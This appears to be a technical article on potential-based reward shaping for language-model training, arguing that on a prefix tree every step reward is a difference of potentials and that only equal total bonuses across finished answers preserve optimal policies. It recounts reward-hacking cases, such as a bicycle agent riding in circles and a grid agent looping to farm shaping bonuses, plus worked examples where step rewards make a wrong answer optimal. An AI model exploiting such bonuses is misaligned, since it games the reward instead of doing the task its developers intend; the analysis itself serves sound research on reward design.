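# Why every step reward is potential-based in prefix-tree language generation

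## Text generation as a tree of prefixes, and what reward shaping is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Reward shaping adds extra rewards along the way to guide the agent before it completes the task. However, the agent may learn to collect the extra rewards and neglect the task. According to a 1999 theorem, one kind of extra reward, a difference of "potentials", leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

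Developers of large language models now shape rewards too, and some of them cite the theorem. *SHAPE* (2026), a method for training models on reasoning problems, introduces rewards of the 1999 form and states that the form guarantees "policy invariance". It then deliberately departs from that form to discourage long answers. But a language model writes by extending a text, and there is only one way to arrive at any given text, so the possible texts form a tree. On a tree, every reward for an intermediate step has the 1999 form, including harmful ones. How much of the guarantee holds depends on what kind of decision process text generation is and on exactly what the theorem assumes.

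### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model takes in a text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The system draws one token, appends it to the text, and feeds the result back in. Researchers describe this loop as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, a rule for moving between states, and rewards. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the usual translation. The state is the prefix h, which is the prompt x together with everything generated so far. The action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the prefix, so it is deterministic. The episode ends at a special end token or at a maximum length, which *Hista and Numca* (2026) includes in the definition.

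The state is the whole text because a Markov state must contain everything that bears on what happens next. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of the token "brown", which could not serve as the state on its own because it carries too little of the history.

Text generation forms a tree when each state is the prefix written so far. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) calls a process history-injective if the current state identifies the history that led to it, and shows that the reachable states of such a process form a tree rooted at the initial state. Text generation qualifies without further assumptions, since two different token sequences are two different prefixes. Chess positions don't identify their histories, because players can reach the same position by different orders of moves. Neither do squares on a grid, which a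 robot can leave and enter again. If a model derives the same intermediate result by two different calculations, it has written two different prefixes, which stay on separate branches however similar they look. The prompt is the root of this prefix tree and the finished answers are its leaves. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the root has 50,000 children and 2.5 billion grandchildren.

Prefixes still form a tree when the model uses outside tools. If the model calls a search engine and the result is added to the text, the transition becomes random, but the new prefix contains the result and so still determines the history that led to it.

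Tokens are often too fine a unit, so developers group them into steps, such as one line of working in a mathematical solution. SHAPE, for example, treats reasoning as a decision process over segments of text. The state is still the prefix, but each action is now a whole step, so the tree has fewer and longer branches. The argument holds for any choice of unit.

### Returns, and two kinds of reward

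A policy is a rule that assigns each state a probability for every available action. For a language model, the policy is the network, and the probability of a complete answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in an episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps of delay adds about 0.35 to the return. At γ = 1, later rewards count in full. Han and Hu use this setting, as does *Hista and Numca*.

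A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. There may be many optimal policies. For example, if a prompt has two correct answers and each earns a reward of 1, a policy that always writes the first is optimal, and so is one that picks between them at random. Optimality in the 1999 theorem depends only on the reward, not on the penalty that many training recipes add when the model drifts from its starting behaviour.

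An outcome reward, R(y), depends only on the finished answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the common sources: a model of human preferences, a unit test, a mathematical verifier, and a rule-based score. In training from human preferences, the learned reward also arrives only with the end token, according to *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024).

A single reward at the end gives very little information about a long text. *PAMT* (2026), a method for training translation models, works through the arithmetic for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. The whole reward is on the last token, so the reward-to-go, which is the sum of rewards from a given position to the end, is the same at every token. If a 3,000-token solution goes wrong at the 2,000th token, the 1,999 sound tokens before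 it get the same reward-to-go as the mistake. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as unsolved for models that reason at length.

A step reward F is a reward for a single token or reasoning step, which the developer adds to the outcome reward. It often comes from a process reward model, which is trained to score the individual steps of an answer. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) argues that such models are essentially a way to assign credit. They take a lot of data to build. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) cites VisualPRM, whose developers compiled 400,000 reward samples, and argues for rewarding single tokens because even one step covers many tokens. *PAMT* comes closest to the 1999 terminology of potential-based shaping. It assigns a "process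 potential" to the prefix after k steps, derives a gain for each step, and spreads that gain evenly over the step's tokens.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The word "shaping" comes from experimental psychology. Skinner taught rats to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it, because a rat rewarded only for pushing the lever may never push it. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the idea and soon found problems with it.

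In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. They reported that it "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point". The agent was rewarded on the part of each circle where it headed towards the goal and not penalized on the rest, so it gained reward with every lap.

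Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 theorem, simplifies the story to a row of positions with a goal at the end. Each move earns a reward of −1, except the last, which enters the goal and earns 100. If every forward move except the last also earns a bonus of 3, a forward move earns 2 in total and a backward move still earns −1. An agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring positions then gains 1 per round trip, and with enough round trips it collects more than 100.

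The same thing happens to agents that learn. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues placed an agent in one corner of a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the opposite corner, and gave it a bonus for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, its performance got worse with time as it found a loop that earned the bonus and it stopped pursuing the goal. Right and down were the correct directions, but the scheme failed because it rewarded those moves without penalizing the agent for undoing them.

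Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, supplied the remedy. Attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and make the bonus for a move from s to s′ depend on the two potentials:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add a bonus of 3 for each step forward, but now they also subtract 3 for each step back. A step forward and back totals (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without the bonus.

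What holds for this row holds for every loop. Take γ = 1 and a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The bonuses along it are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the path is a loop, then sₙ is s₀ and the total is zero, whatever the potentials and however long the loop. With discounting the cancellation still works, because the factor γ inside F matches the extra step of delay on the next bonus. For two moves,

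[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

and for n moves the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Only the two ends of the path and its length remain.

### What the theorem states

Ng and colleagues proved two things, and they need different conditions.

The first half is sufficiency. If F has the potential form, then every policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R, and the other way round. This holds for any transitions and any original reward. The proof that Klassen presents takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return available to an agent that takes action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

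Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where E averages over the possible next states s′ and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. The result is

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, and Q − Φ is its solution. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

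The second half of the theorem is that the potential form is necessary. If F does not have this form, then for some transitions and some original reward R, no policy optimal under R + F is optimal under R. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014), which extends the theorem to games with several players, uses a three-state counterexample modelled on the one from 1999. From state A the agent can go straight to C, where the episode ends, or take a detour through B. With γ = 1 and a bonus of 1 per move, the detour collects a bonus of 2 and the direct route collects 1. Suppose the original reward is 0.5, half the difference between the bonuses, for the direct move and 0 for every other move. Without the bonus, the direct route is better by 0.5 to 0. With the bonus, the detour is better by 2 to 1.5. A potential-based bonus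 could not have produced this difference, because both routes would have collected Φ(C) − Φ(A).

The counterexample works because its designer can choose the transitions. The necessity result applies to someone who knows nothing about how the states connect and wants a bonus that is safe in every case. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this condition in their abstract, where they say that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, point out that the original proof assumes so little knowledge that a jump from any state to any other is still possible. They showed that for discounted tasks without end, the potential form is still the only safe one under certain kinds of partial knowledge, such as knowing that the world is a grid but not where its walls are.

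Sufficiency also depends on conditions. For the undiscounted case, Klassen's slides list two: there is a single absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns no further reward, and every policy eventually reaches it. In language models, a maximum length guarantees that generation ends. But a prefix tree has a separate end state for each finished answer, so it lacks the single end state that would give every route the same final potential.

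Text generation differs from the bicycle task because a model can never return to an earlier state. Even when it repeats itself, the text gets longer and the prefix is new, so there is no loop for a bonus to reward. The three-state counterexample can't be built from prefixes either, because it needs a state that can be reached by two routes, and each prefix has only one. The absence of loops does not by itself show that step rewards are harmless. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) observes that a bonus the agent can collect only once, for passing a milestone, cannot accumulate but can still change which course of action comes out best. The 1999 form addressed problems caused by loops and by multiple routes to the same state, which leaves the question of what the theorem guarantees when neither can occur.

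## Why every step reward on a prefix tree is a difference of potentials

On a prefix tree, anyone can find a potential for any step reward F by adding up the rewards. Start at the prompt and set Φ(x) = 0. Then move outward one step at a time, and let the potential of each new prefix be the potential of the prefix before it plus the reward for the step between them:

Φ(h·a) = Φ(h) + F(h, a)

Here h·a is the prefix h with the token or step a appended. The potential of a prefix is therefore the sum of the step rewards along the path to it. Subtracting Φ(h) from both sides gives F(h, a) = Φ(h·a) − Φ(h), which is the 1999 form with γ = 1.

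The rule gives each prefix exactly one potential because, as *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (2026) states, each state after the first has exactly one parent and exactly one action leads from the parent to it. F can depend on the chosen token even though Φ depends only on the prefix, because adding different tokens to a prefix always produces different prefixes. In other decision processes, two actions can lead from one state to the same next state and earn different rewards, and then no potential on the states can reproduce both.

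The argument holds whatever F rewards. A penalty of 0.001 per token has the potential −0.001 times the number of tokens so far. A bonus of 0.1 for every "therefore" has the potential 0.1 times the number of times the word has appeared. The scores of a process reward model also have a potential, as would a table of random numbers with one entry for each step in the tree.

Each training prompt is the root of its own tree, and the construction applies to each tree separately. The starting value of 0 is only a convention, because adding the same constant to every potential in a tree doesn't change the differences between them.

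### A tree with four answers

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question in two steps. It can begin with step A or step B, and each has two possible second steps. A process reward model gives A a reward of 0.6 and B a reward of 0.1, and scores the second steps as follows.

| Prefix | Reward for the last step | Potential Φ | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (the prompt) | none | 0 | |
| A | +0.6 | 0.6 | |
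| B | +0.1 | 0.1 | |
| A1 | +0.3 | 0.9 | correct |
| A2 | +0.8 | 1.4 | wrong |
| B1 | +0.4 | 0.5 | correct |
| B2 | +0.1 | 0.2 | wrong |

Each reward is the difference between two entries in the potential column. For example, the step from A to A2 earns 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. The potentials of the four finished answers (0.9, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.2) are also their total bonuses, because B(y) is the sum of the step rewards along the path and the path starts from 0. The process reward model mistakenly gives the wrong answer A2 the highest total, but its scores still have the potential form.

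The construction also works in reverse. If the prompt scores 0 and every other prefix is given any score, the differences between neighbouring scores are step rewards that add up to the score of the finished answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this to split a reward for a whole answer into terms for its steps, provided the model's internal representations of any two different prefixes also differ. In the four-answer tree, suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and A and B both score 0.5. The first step then earns 0.5, a correct second step earns another 0.5, and a wrong second step loses 0.5, so the sums are 1 and 0. A could instead score 0.9, with 0.1 for the step to A1 and −0.9 for the step to A2, because only the scores of the prompt and the finished answers have to stay fixed.

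### Counting rewards and potentials

A tree with N nodes has N − 1 edges, because every node except the root has exactly one edge leading into it. A step reward assigns one number to each edge, so it has N − 1 free values. A potential assigns one number to each node, but adding the same constant to all N numbers leaves the differences between them unchanged, so only N − 1 of the choices affect the rewards. The four-answer tree has seven nodes and six edges, so a potential has six free differences to match the six step rewards.

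Proving that every step reward has a potential takes linear algebra as well as the equal numbers. The map from potentials to step rewards is linear, and it gives zero everywhere only for constant potentials. Its outputs therefore form a space of N − 1 dimensions, which is the whole space of step rewards.

A connected graph with n nodes and m edges has only n − 1 free potential differences to match m rewards, a shortfall of m − n + 1. *From a Scalar Parabolic Oscillator to Topological Thermostats* (2026), a work on flows in networks, gives this number as the dimension of the graph's cycle space, which is the number of independent loops when edge directions are ignored. Each independent loop adds one equation that the rewards must satisfy to have a potential. A tree has no loops, so its rewards don't have to satisfy any such equation.

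### Where two paths meet

Suppose a graph has four states, and an agent can go from S to T through either U or V. The two steps through U earn 1 each, and the steps through V earn 0.2 and 0.3. With γ = 1, Φ(T) − Φ(S) would have to equal 2 to match the rewards through U and 0.5 to match those through V, so no potential fits both. Because the graph has four nodes and four edges, its step rewards must satisfy one equation to be differences of potentials, which is that both routes have the same total reward.

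Whether a reward has a potential can therefore depend on which moves are possible. In the grid that Harutyunyan and colleagues used, the agent earned 1 for each move right or down. Going right and then down earns 2, as does going down and then right, so these two routes to the same square are consistent with a potential. But going right and then left earns 1 and returns the agent to the square where it started, so the bonus has no potential. If the agent could never move left or up, the same bonus would have a potential equal to the column number plus the row number.

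Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to use arbitrary advice of this kind and keep the guarantee of the 1999 theorem. Their method learns a potential for each state-action pair while the agent learns the task, by treating the negative of the advice as a reward and estimating its long-run value. Once that estimate is accurate, the difference γΦ(next) − Φ(current) equals the original advice on average. They argued that the optimal policy stays the same if the potential starts at zero.

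Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. When the bonuses cancel along a path, the potential at the moment the agent acts remains, and it is no longer zero as it was at the start of training. By then the potential differs between actions, so it can change which action ranks first. The earlier grid and pole-balancing experiments had used only good advice, so they couldn't show the problem. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but with it good advice no longer made learning faster. They proposed leaving the rewards alone and letting the advice directly influence the choice of actions, with this influence fading to zero. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the case as a reason to examine claims of invariance carefully.

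On a prefix tree, a running total of the step rewards gives an exact potential, whereas Harutyunyan and colleagues needed a second learning process to find one. Writing F as a difference of potentials doesn't make it safer, though. The model still receives the same numbers at the same steps, so if F changed the optimal answer before it was rewritten, it still does.

### The discounted potential

With a discount factor below 1, the potential has to satisfy F(h, a) = γΦ(h·a) − Φ(h). Solving for the new potential gives

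Φ(h·a) = [Φ(h) + F(h, a)] / γ

The rule again starts at the prompt and moves outward, but now it divides by γ at every step. Let h_t be the prefix after t steps and F_k the reward for the step taken from h_k. After two steps the potential is

Φ(h₂) = [Φ(x) + F₀ + γF₁] / γ²

and after t steps it is

Φ(h_t) = γ^(−t) [Φ(x) + F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(t−1)F_(t−1)]

The bracket contains the starting potential and the discounted sum of the rewards so far. In the four-answer tree with γ = 0.9, prefix A has the potential 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 and the wrong answer A2 has (0.67 + 0.8)/0.9 ≈ 1.63. The discounted potential of A2 minus the potential of A is 0.9 × 1.63 − 0.67 ≈ 0.8, which is the reward for the second step.

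This holds for any γ above 0. At γ = 0 the rule would divide by zero. The shaping term also reduces to −Φ(h), which is the same for every action, so a step reward that differs between two tokens has no potential.

The factor γ^(−t) makes these potentials very large in long texts. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the first token gets a reward of 1, with no reward after it. The potential is then about 23,000 for a prefix of 1,000 tokens and over 12 trillion for one of 3,000 tokens. It grows because the reward for each later step, which is γ times the new potential minus the old one, must be zero, so each new potential must equal the old one divided by γ.

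The return does not grow in the same way, because it weights the final potential by γ^t, which cancels the factor exactly and leaves the discounted sum of the step rewards. Training a model doesn't require computing the large potentials, but they matter for theory because proofs about potential-based shaping often assume that the potential is bounded. The issue doesn't arise in many language-model recipes because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, training from human feedback typically doesn't discount.

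### Potentials as gradients

Jenner and colleagues express this in terms of calculus. In physics, the gradient of a potential is a force field, and the work the force does on an object depends only on where the object starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues treat a decision process as a graph, with states as nodes and possible transitions as edges, and define the gradient of a potential Φ as the reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on each edge. The counterpart of a line integral is the return, the discounted sum of rewards along a path. When the rewards are the gradient of Φ, the return after T steps again telescopes to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

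They then distinguish two properties. A reward is *finitely conservative* if any two finite paths with the same start, end and length have the same return. It is *conservative* if any two infinite paths with the same start have the same return. They prove that a reward is conservative exactly when it is the gradient of a bounded potential, and that adding a conservative reward never changes the set of optimal policies. Conversely, if the agent can choose which of the possible next states it enters, any added reward that preserves the optimal policies for every original reward must be conservative. A language model meets this condition when it writes without outside tools, because each token leads to its own prefix.

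On a prefix tree, every step reward is trivially finitely conservative, because only one path connects the prompt to a given prefix and there is no second path to compare it with. Being conservative is a much stricter condition, because it requires paths that end in different places to collect the same amount. The four answers in the worked tree collect different amounts, so the reward there is finitely conservative but not conservative.

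Jenner and colleagues also define a test for rewards that can't be gradients. A *diamond* is a pair of two-step paths with the same start and end, like the two routes from S to T above, and the *curl* of the reward on that diamond is the difference between the two returns. Without discounting, the curl in the example is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Gradients always have zero curl. Jenner and colleagues prove that a reward with zero curl is also conservative if the graph is "diamond-complete", meaning that any two transitions out of the same state can continue to a common next state. A prefix tree isn't diamond-complete, because its branches never rejoin. It has no diamonds to test, so every step reward passes, and we can't conclude anything about optimal policies from that result.

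Tests of this kind can also miss real conflicts. *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (Lim, 2015) introduces the undiscounted version of this calculus, in which the curl adds up the values around a triangle. A square without diagonals contains no triangles, so a flow of 1 along each of its four sides passes the curl test. But this flow adds up to 4 around the square, while a gradient would add up to 0.

Jenner and colleagues also show that every reward on a finite graph splits uniquely into a gradient and a remainder with zero *divergence*, which gives a second way to reach the construction. The divergence at a state is a weighted sum of the rewards on its outgoing edges minus γ times a weighted sum of those on its incoming edges. In a finite prefix tree with γ above 0, a finished answer has no outgoing edges, so the remainder on the edge into it must be zero. The prefixes one step earlier then have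 only zeros on their outgoing edges, so the remainder on the edges into them must also be zero, and so on back to the prompt. The remainder is therefore zero on every edge, and the reward is a gradient.

Jenner and colleagues put two rewards in the same class if they differ by a gradient, and Rafailov and colleagues likewise call two rewards equivalent if they differ by Φ(next) − Φ(current). On a tree, any two rewards differ in this way, so there is only one class. A reward of 1 for every correct answer is therefore equivalent to a reward of 1 for every wrong answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this in their main theorem because the potential they use is the value of the best continuation, which they set to zero at every finished answer. Their definition of equivalence does not include this condition.

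### A gradient that changes the optimum

Jenner and colleagues recognised that a reward can be a gradient and still change what the agent should do, and gave an example in an appendix. The states are the integers. From 0 the agent can go to 1 or −1, and after that it can only move further from 0 on the same side. (The printed rule, |s′| = |s| + 1, would also allow a jump from 1 to −2, which the example has to exclude.) At most one path connects any two states, so every reward on this graph is the gradient of some potential. Yet the two directions can have different returns, and a reward that favours one of them can change which direction the agent should take.

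For example, let γ = 0.9, and let the added reward be 1 for every step on the positive side and 0 on the negative side. The total discounted added reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in the positive direction and 0 in the negative direction. If the original reward is 5 for the first step in the negative direction and 0 otherwise, the added reward changes the optimal direction from negative to positive. With Φ(0) = 0, the potential at the positive integer n is 10(0.9^(−n) − 1), which grows without limit. Starting from Φ(0) = −10 instead makes the potential exactly −10 at every positive integer, but then the potential on the negative side is −10 × 0.9^(−n), which falls without limit. A single starting value can't keep both branches bounded when their returns differ. The usual proof of invariance requires the last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), to shrink to zero as the path gets longer, and on at least one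 of the branches it doesn't.

Text has a maximum length, so its potentials are always bounded, however large. The theorem about bounded potentials still doesn't cover every step reward, because Jenner and colleagues assume that paths never end. They model a terminal state as one with a loop back to itself. Han and Hu similarly describe the end of a text as an absorbing state that earns no reward. The loop is an edge like any other, so a true gradient must equal γΦ(y) − Φ(y) on it. If the loop gives no reward and γ is below 1, this requires Φ(y) = 0.

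The rewards on the loop would cancel the bonus. For answer A2 at γ = 0.9, each turn would carry a penalty of 0.1 × 1.63 ≈ 0.163, and the discounted penalties add up to 1.63. Discounted back two steps to the prompt, that is 0.81 × 1.63 ≈ 1.32. The two step rewards are worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.32 from the same point, so the agent would lose everything it had earned. In practice, step rewards stop when the answer stops, so the penalties are never applied. With γ = 1, the loop reward is Φ(y) − Φ(y) = 0 for any potential, so requiring a gradient there does not constrain Φ(y). *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) therefore states the condition separately. It lets the potential depend on the whole history, as it does on a prefix tree, but requires the potential to be zero at the end and the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the return.

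The freedom that a tree allows goes beyond potentials. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked which goals a reward function can express. One example is caution, where a person might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A second reward whose return is, say, the square root of the first return could express this preference, but they prove that no such reward exists in general. If γ is at least 0.5 and two returns rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, one return must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

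Skalse and Abate note that tree-shaped processes are an exception, in which one return can be an arbitrary transformation of another. The last state on a branch identifies the whole path, so the reward for the last step can be chosen to give any desired total. They give the exception little weight because building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different environment. The first objection is weak for text generated without outside tools, because the developer knows exactly how each token changes the state. The second also applies to potentials, because if two branches of the tree merged into one state, the same step rewards would in general have no potential.

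## What decides which answers are optimal: the total bonus on a finished answer

The total bonus B(y), the sum of the step rewards along the path to a finished answer y, separates harmless bonuses from harmful ones. The potential-based form from 1999 doesn't distinguish them, because every step reward on a prefix tree has that form. The argument is simplest for a single prompt, no discounting (γ = 1), and a model that writes without outside tools.

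A finished answer earns its outcome reward R(y) and every step reward on the way, so its return is R(y) + B(y). If a policy π writes y with probability π(y), its expected return is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [R(y) + B(y)]

where the sum runs over all finished answers. The step rewards enter this formula only through their totals. Two step rewards with the same total for every answer therefore give every policy the same expected return, even if one pays at the first token and the other only at the last.

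A policy can also spread its probability over the answers in any way at all. Suppose the four answers A1, A2, B1 and B2 of the worked tree should have probabilities 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0. The policy then takes step A with probability 0.4 and continues from A to A1 with probability 0.75, and it takes step B with probability 0.6 and always continues to B1. The same recipe works on any prefix tree: at each prefix, divide the probability among the next steps according to the target probability of the answers that lie beyond them. Since nothing restricts the probabilities π(y), the highest value of J comes from putting all of them on the answers with the highest R(y) + B(y). A policy is optimal exactly when it writes only those answers. (As in the 1999 theorem, a policy is any such rule, whether or not a particular network could represent it.)

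### Bonuses that are safe for every outcome reward

A step reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for every outcome reward R exactly when the total bonus B(y) is the same for all finished answers y.

If every finished answer has the same total bonus c, the bonus adds c to every policy's expected return, so the entire ranking of policies stays the same.

For the other direction, suppose that B(y₁) is greater than B(y₂) for two answers y₁ and y₂. Let R be 1 for these two answers and 0 for all others. Under R alone, a policy that always writes y₂ is optimal. Adding the bonus gives y₁ a higher return than y₂, so that policy is no longer optimal and the set of optimal policies has changed.

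The proof uses an ordinary outcome reward, that of a mathematics problem with two correct solutions. Most problems have far more than two, because a model can word the same solution in many ways. Unless all of these solutions receive the same total bonus, some of them become suboptimal.

Full invariance means that the shaped reward and the original reward R have the same optimal policies. Safe inclusion requires only that every policy optimal under the shaped reward is also optimal under R, so some of R's optimal policies may be lost. Losing some correct answers this way may be acceptable if the remaining optimal answers are still correct.

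Safe inclusion also requires equal totals if it has to hold for every R. Take the same two answers, let R(y₂) be half the difference between their totals, and let R be 0 for every other answer. Only y₂ is optimal under R. With the bonus added, y₁ scores higher than y₂ by the other half of the difference, so no optimal policy ever writes y₂. The three-state counterexample to non-potential bonuses worked the same way, but its two routes led to one end state. Here the routes end at different leaves, so the bonus can make the optimal answer suboptimal and still be a difference of potentials.

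### Bonuses that are safe for one outcome reward

A developer who trains against a fixed verifier doesn't need a guarantee for every R. Let R* be the highest outcome reward that any answer earns, and call the answers that earn it the best answers. Full invariance for this R requires two things:

- all the best answers have the same total bonus b
- every other answer y satisfies R(y) + B(y) < R* + b

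If either condition fails, the set of top-scoring answers changes, and the set of optimal policies changes with it.

Safe inclusion only requires that, with bonuses added, at least one of the best answers scores higher than every answer outside that group. If b is now the highest total bonus among the best answers, the condition is again R(y) + B(y) < R* + b for every answer y outside the group. Any best answer with a total bonus below b is no longer optimal.

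In the worked tree, A1 and B1 are correct and earn an outcome reward of 1, while A2 and B2 are wrong and earn 0. Suppose the developer multiplies the step rewards by a weight w before adding them to the outcome reward. The returns R(y) + wB(y) are then as follows.

| Answer | R | B | Return at w = 1 | Return at w = 2 | Return at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (correct) | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
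| A2 (wrong) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| B1 (correct) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| B2 (wrong) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

At w = 1, A1 is the only optimal answer. B1 is just as correct, but its total is 0.4 lower. Any positive weight makes B1 suboptimal, so full invariance fails for every w above 0. Safe inclusion holds until w reaches 2, where the wrong answer A2 has the same total as A1 (1 + 0.9w = 1.4w) and a policy that always writes A2 is also optimal. Above w = 2, A2 is the only optimal answer.

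Finding this threshold requires the totals of both correct and wrong answers. A simpler test compares the spread with the outcome gap. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest totals over all answers, and the outcome gap is the difference between R* and the next-highest outcome reward. If the spread is smaller than the gap, safe inclusion holds, because differences in total bonus are too small to offset the difference in outcome reward. In the worked tree, the spread is 1.2w and the gap is 1, so the test guarantees safety for w below 0.83. The true limit of 2 is higher because the correct answer A1 also has a large total.

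With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, the simple test is the best possible for a developer who doesn't know in advance which answers are correct. If the spread is 1 or more, the only correct answer might have the lowest total, and the answer with the highest total would then tie with it or beat it. In the worked tree, if only B2 were correct, it would return 1 + 0.2w and A2 would return 1.4w, so A2 would tie with B2 at a weight of about 0.83 and beat it at any higher weight. The test is harder to pass when many steps earn rewards. If a process reward model scores each of 20 steps between 0 and 1, the totals can range from 0 to 20, so only a weight below 0.05 is certain to pass.

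When R comes from a model of human preferences, the best answer and the runner-up may differ by a tiny amount, and almost no bonus passes the test. The spread still limits the damage. If y′ is optimal under the shaped reward, then R(y′) + B(y′) is at least R* + b, so

R* − R(y′) ≤ B(y′) − b ≤ spread

A bonus whose total varies by at most 0.05 across finished answers can therefore lower the outcome reward at the optimum by at most 0.05. If the outcome reward is either 0 or 1, this bound is uninformative once the totals vary by 1 or more, because the outcome reward can't fall by more than 1 anyway.

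Full invariance under one fixed R is possible even when the totals differ. Suppose again that the scores in the worked tree are 0.5 for A and B, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The step rewards then total 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, which doubles the outcome reward and satisfies both conditions. The same step rewards would fail if the outcome reward also counted A2 as correct, because A1 and A2 would then be tied under R but have different totals.

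### What happens below the optimum

Both requirements concern only optimal policies, and a training run may never reach one. In the worked tree at w = 1, a policy that always writes B1 is always correct and has an expected shaped return of 1.5. A policy that chooses between A1 and A2 with equal probability is correct only half the time, but it has the higher expected shaped return, (1.9 + 1.4)/2 = 1.65, even though safe inclusion holds at this weight.

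Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, remark that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, because training algorithms often don't find a global optimum. They show that two rewards rank all lotteries (probability distributions over whole trajectories) identically exactly when one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. With a single prompt, a policy is a lottery over finished answers, so a bonus added to R preserves the full ranking only if B equals a multiple of R plus a constant, with a multiple greater than −1. Doubling the outcome reward meets this condition. The original scores in the worked tree don't, because they give different totals to two answers with the same outcome reward. To preserve the ranking for every R, a bonus must give every finished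 answer the same total.

Skalse and colleagues also give an exact condition for two rewards to have the same optimal actions in every state, including states that an optimal policy never visits. The condition can be used to find where in a tree a bonus changes the best choice. It holds when there is a function Ψ on the states such that, for every state and action, the expected value of the new reward plus γΨ(next) is at most Ψ(current), with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the old reward. This Ψ is the value of the best continuation under the new reward. Their theorem assumes γ is below 1, but on a finite tree with γ = 1 the same function can be computed by working backwards from the answers.

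In the worked tree at w = 1, the correct second step after A earns 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 and the wrong one earns 0.8, so Ψ(A) = 1.3. After B, the correct step earns 1.4 and the wrong one earns 0.1, so Ψ(B) = 1.4. The correct second step therefore stays optimal after both A and B. At the prompt, step A is worth 0.6 + 1.3 = 1.9 and step B is worth 0.1 + 1.4 = 1.5. Both first steps were optimal under the outcome reward because both can lead to a correct answer. With the bonus, only A is optimal, so the condition fails for B.

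### Equal totals and a potential of zero at the end

All finished answers have the same total bonus if and only if the step rewards can be written using a potential that is zero at every finished answer. Both directions of the proof use the telescoping sum.

If F is the difference of a potential Φ with Φ(y) = 0 for every finished answer y, then the total bonus is B(y) = Φ(y) − Φ(x) = −Φ(x). This depends only on the prompt x, so every answer to x has the same total bonus.

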